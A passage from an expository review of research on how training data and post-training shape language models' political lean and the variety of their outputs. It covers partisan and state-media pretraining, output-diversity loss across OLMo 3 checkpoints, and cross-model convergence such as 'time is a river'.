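An experiment that changes the data can avoid these problems. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Three contained news from left-wing, centrist or right-wing outlets, and the other three contained Reddit posts from left-wing, right-wing or non-political forums. Feng and colleagues removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing.

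They measured the result with the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire that turns responses to 62 statements into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each between −10 and 10. Left-wing text generally moved the models towards the left or liberal end, and right-wing text moved them the other way. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training on more text and making more passes through it did not push the models to the extremes.

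The political compass test is a crude measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that its statements are vague, its scoring is unclear, it deals with Western debates, and critics accuse it of a libertarian bias. The way they applied it adds some doubt, because RoBERTa only had to fill in the missing word in "I ___ with this statement". Training on a forum full of arguments could have made "disagree" more likely whatever the forum's politics. Models also give different answers when they must choose from fixed options than when they can write freely, according to work cited in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025).

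The effects on practical tasks do not depend on the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa and four partisan versions of it to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each. Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%, but the models differed in how accurately they detected hate speech against particular groups. For hate speech against Black people, accuracy was 89.9% after training on left-wing news and 88.0% after training on right-wing Reddit posts. For hate speech against White people, the corresponding figures were 86.2% and 86.9%. Models trained on left-wing text were stricter with misinformation from right-wing media and more lenient with misinformation from outlets such as CNN, while models trained on right-wing text did the opposite.

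Combining the partisan models raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single model. A developer could therefore keep the slanted sources and combine several models instead of searching for one balanced corpus. But combining models often improves accuracy anyway, so the mixture of political views may not account for all of the gain.

### State media in the training data

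A more recent experiment used a newer model and better controls. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text: news that the Chinese government had scripted, unscripted news from state-controlled media that matched the scripted news in topic and date, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

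After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 random web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Since both versions had the same amount of extra Chinese text, the difference must come largely from the text's content. The effect was weaker in other languages, and among those it was strongest in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

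The experiment may overstate the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese, and the articles were added late in training. In the CLIP experiments, late data had an outsized influence on one kind of bias. But state media are not rare in real corpora. Waight and colleagues found text matching state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public web corpus, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up 7.8% of web data in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur.

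Commercial models show the pattern one would expect from such data. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons are correlational, and people who write in a country's language may simply like its government more. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) finds that the language of the request matters most on issues related to China, while the country where the model was developed better predicts differences on American governance and foreign policy. Counting left-wing and right-wing documents in English would not reveal any of these differences.

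### Pretraining or post-training

Ceron and colleagues conclude that OLMo 3's political direction is already present after pretraining. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, disagree, concluding that the lean is "not principally a function of pretraining data". They gave 46 policy questions from a large US election survey to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base models mostly came out near the political centre. After post-training, all three moved left and ended up close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats.

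The two results can be reconciled because a correlation doesn't measure how strong a model's opinions are. A base model whose opinions all lean left, but only weakly, can correlate with its data as well as a model with strong opinions, yet appear near the centre on an ideological scale. Base models also answer questions inconsistently, which pulls their averages towards zero. On this interpretation, pretraining gives a model a weak political leaning, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. However, the OLMo 3 base model is imperfect evidence of what pretraining does, because its midtraining data already included instructions and answers.

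Even if the lean comes mainly from post-training, the data may still be responsible, since post-training uses data too. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested this by fine-tuning the same base models on two popular SFT datasets, neither of which was meant to teach political views. In WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the items relevant to the test's political and moral topics were neutral. In Alpaca, which consists of model-written instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by one point and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15.

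Preference tuning with two standard datasets then changed the model's views little, because the better and worse answers in them usually differed in style or length and seldom in political stance. Bhatia and colleagues also built a dataset in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on this dataset with DPO greatly strengthened a stance the model already tended to take, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. A reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the earlier model had almost no effect. The same preference data can therefore produce different political stances, depending on the training method and on what the model learned before.

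### How far left depends on the comparison

A developer has to know the size of a model's political lean before trying to correct it, and measurements disagree. Aldahoul and colleagues compared more than 40 models with members of the US Congress and found that most fell between the two parties on the main partisan dimension. Compared with ordinary voters, every model was on the Democratic side. Positions also differed widely between issues, which the averages don't show. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

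The political lean a study measures also depends on the task it gives the models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-played conversations and found that seven of eight models leaned left, while xAI's Grok leaned slightly right, by a margin that could be due to chance. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of news reports and compared these with left-wing and right-wing coverage. By that measure, Google's Gemini leaned right relative to the other models, and GPT leaned slightly left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) did not count a model as biased if it argued for both sides, whereas a test that forces a choice would assign it a position.

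### What politically balanced data would contain

The simplest way to balance the data is to include equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents. The OLMo 3 team would then have to discard about 43% of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3, or 84% of those in the SFT data. But left-leaning documents in these corpora are more often about minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxes, guns and Christianity. A model could still learn mostly one side of each issue, even with equal totals. The labels are also American, because the classifier's instructions defined left and right by the views of Democrats and Republicans. A text in favour of public healthcare might count as left-wing in the United States but be fairly uncontroversial in much of Europe.

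Voter shares would give popular opinions more weight. In one case that Xu and colleagues used, on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Matching the public would require about 54 documents on the Court's side for every 46 against. That is close to an even split, but the two targets would differ widely on a more lopsided question. Using voter shares also raises the problem of choosing a population again, and the shares change from one election to the next.

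Expert opinion is a better guide where a dispute is about facts, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, but it cannot settle how much tax people should pay. Selecting for accuracy may not produce political balance, either. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) finds that reward models, which score answers during training, favoured left-leaning statements even when they were trained to prefer true ones and explicitly political content was removed. Differences in style did not explain most of this lean. The truthfulness data may contain a hidden slant, or true statements may happen to resemble left-wing ones more often on some subjects. A developer who removed the lean without knowing which explanation is right might make the model less accurate.

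Another possibility is to aim for neutral answers. Training on equal amounts of text from each side does not guarantee neutral answers, since a model could learn to argue for one side half the time and for the other side the other half. The WildChat experiment suggests that training on neutral answers works more directly. But someone still has to decide which questions deserve a neutral answer, and Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political neutrality has no clear definition.

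Ceron and colleagues consider real neutrality impossible and do not recommend equal balance. Giving every opinion the same opportunity, they argue, could mean including defences of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights. Feng and colleagues warn that filtering out political text, on the other hand, may censor people and exclude them from political debate. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their training data contain, so that users can choose a model knowingly and outsiders can trace its behaviour to a source and monitor it. Documentation would let researchers compare models whose training data really do differ politically, though it would not make any answer less slanted. A developer could start by reporting how much of the text in each language comes from state media.

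## Where the OLMo 3 models lose variety

A model trained on a corpus with a wide range of opinions, occupations and styles may still write within a much narrower range. In theory, pretraining should preserve the variety, because a model minimizes its training loss by matching the proportions in its data. Researchers can check this with open models and measure how much variety each later stage of training removes.

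### Outputs compared with the training text

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) made this comparison for OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, an older model from the group behind Pythia. They took paragraphs from the training corpora, gave a model the first three tokens of each, and let it write the next two. They then compared 20,000 of these continuations with the originals.

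Most openings have only one continuation in such a sample, so the variety of continuations for a single opening is hard to measure. Wu and Farnia instead calculated the entropy of the openings and continuations together, and subtracted the entropy of the openings:

H(continuation | opening) = H(opening, continuation) − H(opening)

They based both terms on embedding similarities, as in the Vendi score, and took the exponential to get an effective number. This number grows with sample size, so it is useful only for comparing samples of the same size.

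| Source of the continuations | OLMo 1B | Pythia 1B | GPT-Neo 1.3B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 | 339.2 |
| Model, plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 | 298.4 |
| Model, top-p of 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 | 284.6 |
| Model, always the likeliest token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 | 227.4 |

With plain sampling, which draws tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the training text. Larger models did no better. The gap was 12% for both OLMo models, 8% for the Pythia model with one billion parameters, and 10% for the one with 6.9 billion. When the software always chose the most likely token, the gap grew to between 31% and 35%, and most of that gap came from this method of choosing tokens.

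Simple word counts gave the same ranking. The effective number of countries named in the continuations was 54 in OLMo's training text, 42 with plain sampling and 27 when the model always chose the most likely token. The UK and the United States made up 13% of country mentions in the training text and 40% when the model always chose the most likely token. Raising the temperature to about 1.9 restored the overall variety, but a separate language model then rated the continuations as less plausible than the real ones.

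The gap suggests that some narrowing begins in pretraining, though the set-up may exaggerate it. Many of the paragraphs probably came from the middle of a document, while the model started from three tokens with nothing before them. When the models started from 32 tokens and wrote 16, the gap nearly disappeared, with plain sampling only about 1.5% less varied than the training text in all three families.

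Image generators showed larger gaps. ImageNet photographs, matched by category, had an effective number of 54.2. Four generators trained to draw the same categories ranged from 50.0 for DiT-XL-2, the newest, to 17.0 for BigGAN, the oldest. These models learned from the same photographs, so the composition of the data cannot explain the threefold difference between them. On COCO's captioned scenes, the generator U-ViT scored 29.5, compared with 40.5 for the real photographs.

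### Book reviews and contest code

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) studied assistants as well as base models. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's answers to a task vary less in some attribute than the human-written source data for that task. One attribute they examined was whether a book review is positive.

The researchers took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and asked each model to write ten more for each book. A classifier then marked every review as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of books with an average score above 0.95, where 1 means that every review was positive.

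| Source of the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (also trained on human preferences) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The assistants' reviews were therefore more alike and more favourable than the readers', and critical reviews of a controversial book disappeared. The base model stayed close to the readers, so most of the change must have come from post-training. Wu and colleagues attribute it mostly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. But Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat also had different post-training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Wu and colleagues also presume that the training sets included the Goodreads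 reviews, because the dataset is popular, but this is uncertain.

Simple remedies helped only a little. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%, but the two OpenAI models stayed above 97%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 with no top-p cut-off left only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews coherent enough to use.

The second task was to solve 100 easy problems from programming contests. Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions to each problem with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models used a narrower range of algorithms. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions but a great deal among the models' solutions. However, the models were more than twice as likely as people to solve a problem correctly, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Most users would welcome this loss of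 variety, unless the similar programs also shared a security flaw.

### Three lines of training from one base model

Unlike Llama 2, the OLMo 3 checkpoints can be used to find which stage of post-training removes the variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 seven-billion-parameter checkpoints descended from the same base model.

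The Think line learns to write out its reasoning, mainly from the answers of two other models. The Instruct line answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and some examples teach the model to operate other software. Both lines then go through preference tuning and RL. The RL-Zero line applies RL directly to the base model, without SFT or preference tuning. Its six versions differ in what RL rewards, such as correct mathematics, working code or following formatting instructions.

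Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tests, including news summaries, school mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. Most tests had about 500 requests, and each model answered every request 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The main measure of variety was one minus the average embedding similarity between the 16 answers. They scored only the final answers, leaving out the written reasoning.

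The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The −38 for Instruct is easy to misread because Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. At that point, only 38% of the variety was left. Training on the broader Instruct data raised this to 62%. Preference tuning then reduced it to 39%, and RL to 34%.

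Broader SFT data therefore changed when the models lost variety, but the finished Instruct model was no more varied than the finished Think model, and was slightly less varied on 11 of the 15 tests. Someone who measured the models only at the end of SFT would have wrongly concluded that the Instruct data produces a more varied assistant.

The averages also hide large differences between tests. The conclusion that the Instruct line loses its variety mainly in preference tuning holds for only six of the 15 tests. On the other nine, it had lost more by the end of SFT than it lost in preference tuning. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the loss was 73% by the end of SFT and 4% in preference tuning. On CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a program will output, the figures were 9% and 63%.

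On average, 16 answers from the base model had as much variety in meaning as about 3.4 completely different answers, and 16 from either finished model had as much as about 1.8. For stories, this effective number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The variety of words and phrases stayed about the same or rose, and in the stories it more than tripled. Base models tend to repeat phrases within an answer, which may explain part of that rise. A user who compared two stories by their wording could easily miss that they had much the same content.

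### How far the data explain the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss is "determined during training by data composition", which is a stronger claim than their design supports. Because the Instruct line started from a Think checkpoint, its recovery might come from the broader data or simply from retraining a narrow model on something new. Besides having a different number of sources, the Instruct SFT data leave out written reasoning and add the use of software. The preference data also differ. Instruct had about 260,000 pairs and Think about 200,000, and the Instruct pairs included longer conversations and judgements by a GPT model.

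There is also only one model for each line and stage, so we can't tell how much the results would change with another random seed. Elsewhere, Karouzos and colleagues write more cautiously that data composition affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not the level it finally reaches, and they leave direct experiments on the data to future work.

Such an experiment could fine-tune several copies of the base model on the same requests and vary only how many different models wrote the answers. If every copy then went through the same preference tuning, any remaining difference in variety would come from the SFT answers. The experiment would also show whether preference tuning always removes the benefit of broader data.

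Karouzos and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that the Think models' answers are alike because the models write out their reasoning. They gave these models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once. On most tests the answers were about as alike as before, although accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on school mathematics and 32 on HumanEval. The researchers conclude that the narrowing lies in the models' parameters, and that changing how the finished model answers is not enough to undo it.

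Their own scores contradict this for summaries. The table shows the finished Think model's results with and without reasoning. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4.1 mini chose the model's summary over a reference summary.

| Texts to summarise | Variety with reasoning | Variety without | Base model's variety | Preferred with reasoning | Preferred without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 38% | 13% |
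| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 96% | 74% |

Variety roughly doubled, and for Reddit posts it almost returned to the base model's level. The summaries also got worse, so some of the extra variety probably comes from bad summaries, though nobody has measured how much.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they also improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When GPT-4.1 mini compared RL-Zero's stories with the base model's, it chose each about half the time. These results suggest that RL alone need not remove much variety, but they don't show that a developer can skip SFT and preference tuning and still get a good assistant.

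The reward made some difference. RL-Zero models trained on formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those trained on code kept 88%. Many different texts can satisfy a formatting instruction, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them.

### Wrong answers and real narrowing

Losing some of this variety doesn't hurt the user. If a model makes ten different mistakes in 16 attempts at the same sum, correcting them will make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tests with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

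On HumanEval, the base model's variety was 0.411 among all its programs but only 0.123 among the correct ones. For the final Instruct model, the figures were 0.093 and 0.091. Variety fell by 0.318 overall but by only 0.032 among correct programs, so about nine-tenths of the loss came from removing programs that did not work.

On other tests, much more of the loss was real narrowing, meaning that it remained among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues calculate that this share was 83% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and between 57% and 64% in mathematics. For a second programming test, MBPP, they give 38%, but the share is about 62% when calculated from their published scores for the finished Instruct model. The method is also weakened because a base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems, so the two models' correct answers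 do not cover quite the same problems.

A longer RL-Zero run on code raised first-attempt success on HumanEval from about 2% to 67%. Variety across all programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but variety among the correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071, a loss that the overall score doesn't show.

Variety among correct answers is useful in practice because people can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because Think nearly always gave the same answer. On HumanEval, Think succeeded on the first attempt 88% of the time, compared with 81% for Instruct. But when one success in 16 attempts was enough, Instruct scored 98% and Think 96%.

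When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting selects that wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for both the base model and the finished ones. The finished Think model's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9%. Sixteen identical wrong answers might also persuade a user that the answer is reliable.

Stories and questions about values have no correct answers, so researchers cannot split the loss of variety in the same way. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons, and their answers to value questions above the base model's in more than 90%. But a base model is easy to beat because it has not learned to answer requests reliably, and a language model may also give higher ratings to writing that resembles its own.

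On the value questions, which came from a collection called PRISM, both finished models lost 78% of the base model's variety. Sixteen answers contained the equivalent of 1.6 different ones, down from 4.6. Karouzos and colleagues point out that such a score does not show which views have disappeared. Answers could differ in style and examples but all take the same side, or they could be nearly identical except for one sentence that reverses the conclusion.

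A classifier also checked whether sentences in different answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, Think's answers contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, but Instruct's did not. This could mean that Think still expresses several opinions, or only that it is inconsistent. To find out, researchers would have to identify the position each answer takes.

### Why training objectives favour few answers

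SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, so the variety of a model's answers after SFT mainly reflects the variety of the example answers. If two related models wrote most of the examples, the examples cover a narrow range, and the trained model learns that range. The objective can also be changed. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the usual SFT objective with an alternative called TOFU on the same data, and measures both the variety and the quality of the answers.

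RL and preference tuning can narrow the answers even when the data are varied. Without a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, RL favours always giving the highest-scoring answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best result when there is such a penalty. If p₀(a) is the earlier probability of answer a, and r(a) its reward, the new probability is

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

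where τ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. No answer that was possible before drops to exactly zero, and the paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty merely works against a pressure that the objective itself creates, and that developers must tune it carefully.

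The formula supports the second view, because a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A's probability rises to 73% with τ at 0.1 and to 99.3% with τ at 0.02, where a user would hardly ever see B. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, which raises the reward most for rare answers. The model then does best by giving answers in proportion to their original rewards, here 55% A and 45% B.

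DPO aims for the same result as the formula but infers the rewards from people's or models' choices between two answers, A and B. It assumes that the difference in reward between A and B equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A and 40% prefer B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the formula raises them to the power 1/τ. With τ at 0.1, a common setting, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Even if the preference data represented the judges perfectly, a model that was equally likely to give either answer at first would end up giving A 98% of the time and B only 2%.

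Real training usually stops well short of this limit, and the OLMo 3 results only partly fit the theory. The OLMo team used no penalty in RL, which should have made narrowing worse, yet the Think model became slightly more varied at that stage. One reason may be that the program that checks mathematics gives every correct solution the same score, whatever its method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without a penalty, the model could also return to answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But the same RL method made the Instruct model less varied, and on GSM8K that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

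They offer a similar explanation for preference tuning. After SFT, the Think model's answers were already so alike that there was little variety left to lose, while the Instruct model still had more. This fits the averages, but they did not test it separately.

A weaker pull towards the preferred answer would keep more variety, but it would affect every kind of request. With τ at 1, the model in the example would give A 60% of the time, matching the judges. But if 90% of judges preferred a true statement to a false one, the model would make the false statement 10% of the time at the same setting. With τ at 0.1, it would almost never do so. A single setting cannot both preserve disagreements about taste and remove errors that some judges overlook, so a developer who wants both has to treat the two kinds of request differently.

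## The metaphor "time is a river": why different models give the same answer

Models from competing companies often give the same answer, even though their training datasets differ. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river. The OLMo 3 checkpoints don't explain this agreement, because they show only how answers become less varied within one family of models.

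### Twenty-five models and one river

For that study, Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. They had a language model pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as requests for a story, a slogan or some ideas, and called this collection Infinity-Chat. They showed 100 of these requests to three people each, and for 89 of them, at least two of the three agreed that the request was open-ended.

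The similarity scores were high. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

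The researchers plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to the metaphor prompt in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They named the overall pattern the Artificial Hivemind. They suggested that shared data or text written by other models might explain it, but did not test any cause.

### How much survives the critique

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Many other images appeared too, most in fewer than seven answers each.

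They also labelled 2,150 answers from the original study. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so the second cluster was not a major theme. The two-dimensional plot was a poor guide, because such a plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers in the new data.

The long tail overstates how varied the answers were, since much of it comes from five models that tended to reply with several options. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.9. But of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the internet, time drew the least varied answers from individual models.

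Their other main objection concerns the similarity threshold. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high does not prove that two answers share an idea. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That share is two to three times as large, and the difference is what remains of the effect under the stricter comparison.

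The original study also had no human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors from paid online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues argued that a lasting solution requires changes to training, since the special sampling method left most of the sameness in place. The critics replied that the failure of one method is weak evidence about others, and tested five new wordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied, though nobody assessed the quality of the metaphors. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. However, the share of unclassifiable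 answers roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance.

The critique therefore does not refute the basic observation. Most models do choose the river, and the newer models repeated themselves about as much as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model. But the evidence did not show that models are less varied than people.

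### Similar content in different words

Embeddings may also miss differences that readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matched answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity had no reliable relation to their ratings of similarity in form, which depended mostly on lists, headings and length.

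The team then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures. To put these on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where each D is an average distance: between random answers, between different models' answers to the same request, and between one model's own answers to it. If N is 1, two models' answers are no further apart than two answers from the same model. If N is 0, they are as far apart as random answers.

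For embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives an N of 0.91. N was only 0.34 for shared word sequences and about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close an answer. Two assistants asked the same question will therefore tend to give similar content in different words, with different opening phrases.

Whether models are growing more alike also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed reliably, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%, so newer models may keep closer to the same theme while sharing fewer specific points. The releases differed in size and design, and most were fairly small, so the trend may not hold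 for the largest systems.

### One word from 105 models

A simpler test doesn't use embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. It counted two answers as the same only if the words matched, ignoring plurals and variant spellings.

Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Oak led just as clearly when models could reply at any length, so the one-word rule did not create the pattern.

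The census also compares models with people, although not on metaphors. Psychologists had earlier asked American students to list members of categories, 20 of which match categories in the census. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. When listing trees, 31% of the students named oak first. To make the comparison fairer, Parikh also gave each model a single vote in 14 categories. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

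The two tasks differ because the students answered around 2004 and knew they could go on to list more examples. A group of people can also be more uniform than models. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, which models chose in only 2 of 820 answers. Still, models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett had also found that models' responses to creativity tests resembled one another more than people's did.

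Asking for something less obvious made the answers only somewhat more varied. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits instead of four, but many models gave the same one, durian, which made up 44% of the answers.

The frequency of words in training text does not seem to explain which answers models choose. Parikh compared the answers with general word frequencies and found that the models' top answer was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but got 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer would get 12% of responses on average, but it got 63%.

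This rules out the simplest training-data explanation, but not more plausible ones. Recipes can mention potatoes thousands of times without offering them as an example of a vegetable. A better test would count how often each word appears in the corpus as an example of its category, or how often "river" follows "time is a".

### Where the favourite images come from

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, changed a model's fine-tuning data to find out where the river metaphor comes from. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples of requests and answers, none of which involved writing a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 metaphors left out the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images the researchers expected the model to use for them.

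For most topics, the fine-tuned model still used certain metaphors much more often than others. It compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these pairings, so the model had probably learned them in pretraining and learned only how to set out an answer from fine-tuning.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic. In some runs the metaphor used the model's favourite image, and in others an implausible one about food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The table gives the percentage of answers that used the favourite image when they updated all of the model's parameters.

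| Topic and favourite image | Format examples only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57 | 90 | 39 |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79 | 75 | 32 |
| Doubt: shadow | 20 | 39 | 16 |
| Language: map | 31 | 59 | 18 |
| Hope: seed | 30 | 60 | 26 |

For four of the five topics, one extra example made the favourite much more common. The food images never appeared in the answers, even though the model went through the training data about 14 times. In the main version of the experiment, which trained a small set of added parameters, the model's original sixth-choice image reached only 1% to 12% after one example. When the team varied the number of copies for time, one copy was enough to make the river metaphor more common, but the sandwich metaphor needed five to seven.

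Fortier and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion, which is that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one, and that more diverse fine-tuning data may not directly solve the problem. Five to seven copies did introduce the sandwich, and real fine-tuning datasets have millions of examples, in which one image could easily appear hundreds of times. The last column of the table also shows that the food examples weakened every favourite, even though the model did not copy them. This suggests that a few surprising examples may weaken a model's preferences without adding new ones. The photograph fell from 79% to 32%. Another training run might give a different figure, but a drop of 47 points is too large to come from the random choice of 100 answers.

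If the favourites come from pretraining, base models should have them too. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models with several kinds of opening text. A plain opening, "Here is a metaphor about time", gave varied results. Llama, for example, compared time to a rubber band and to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as an assistant might, the answers became much more alike. The table shows each base model's most common image with that opening.

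| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
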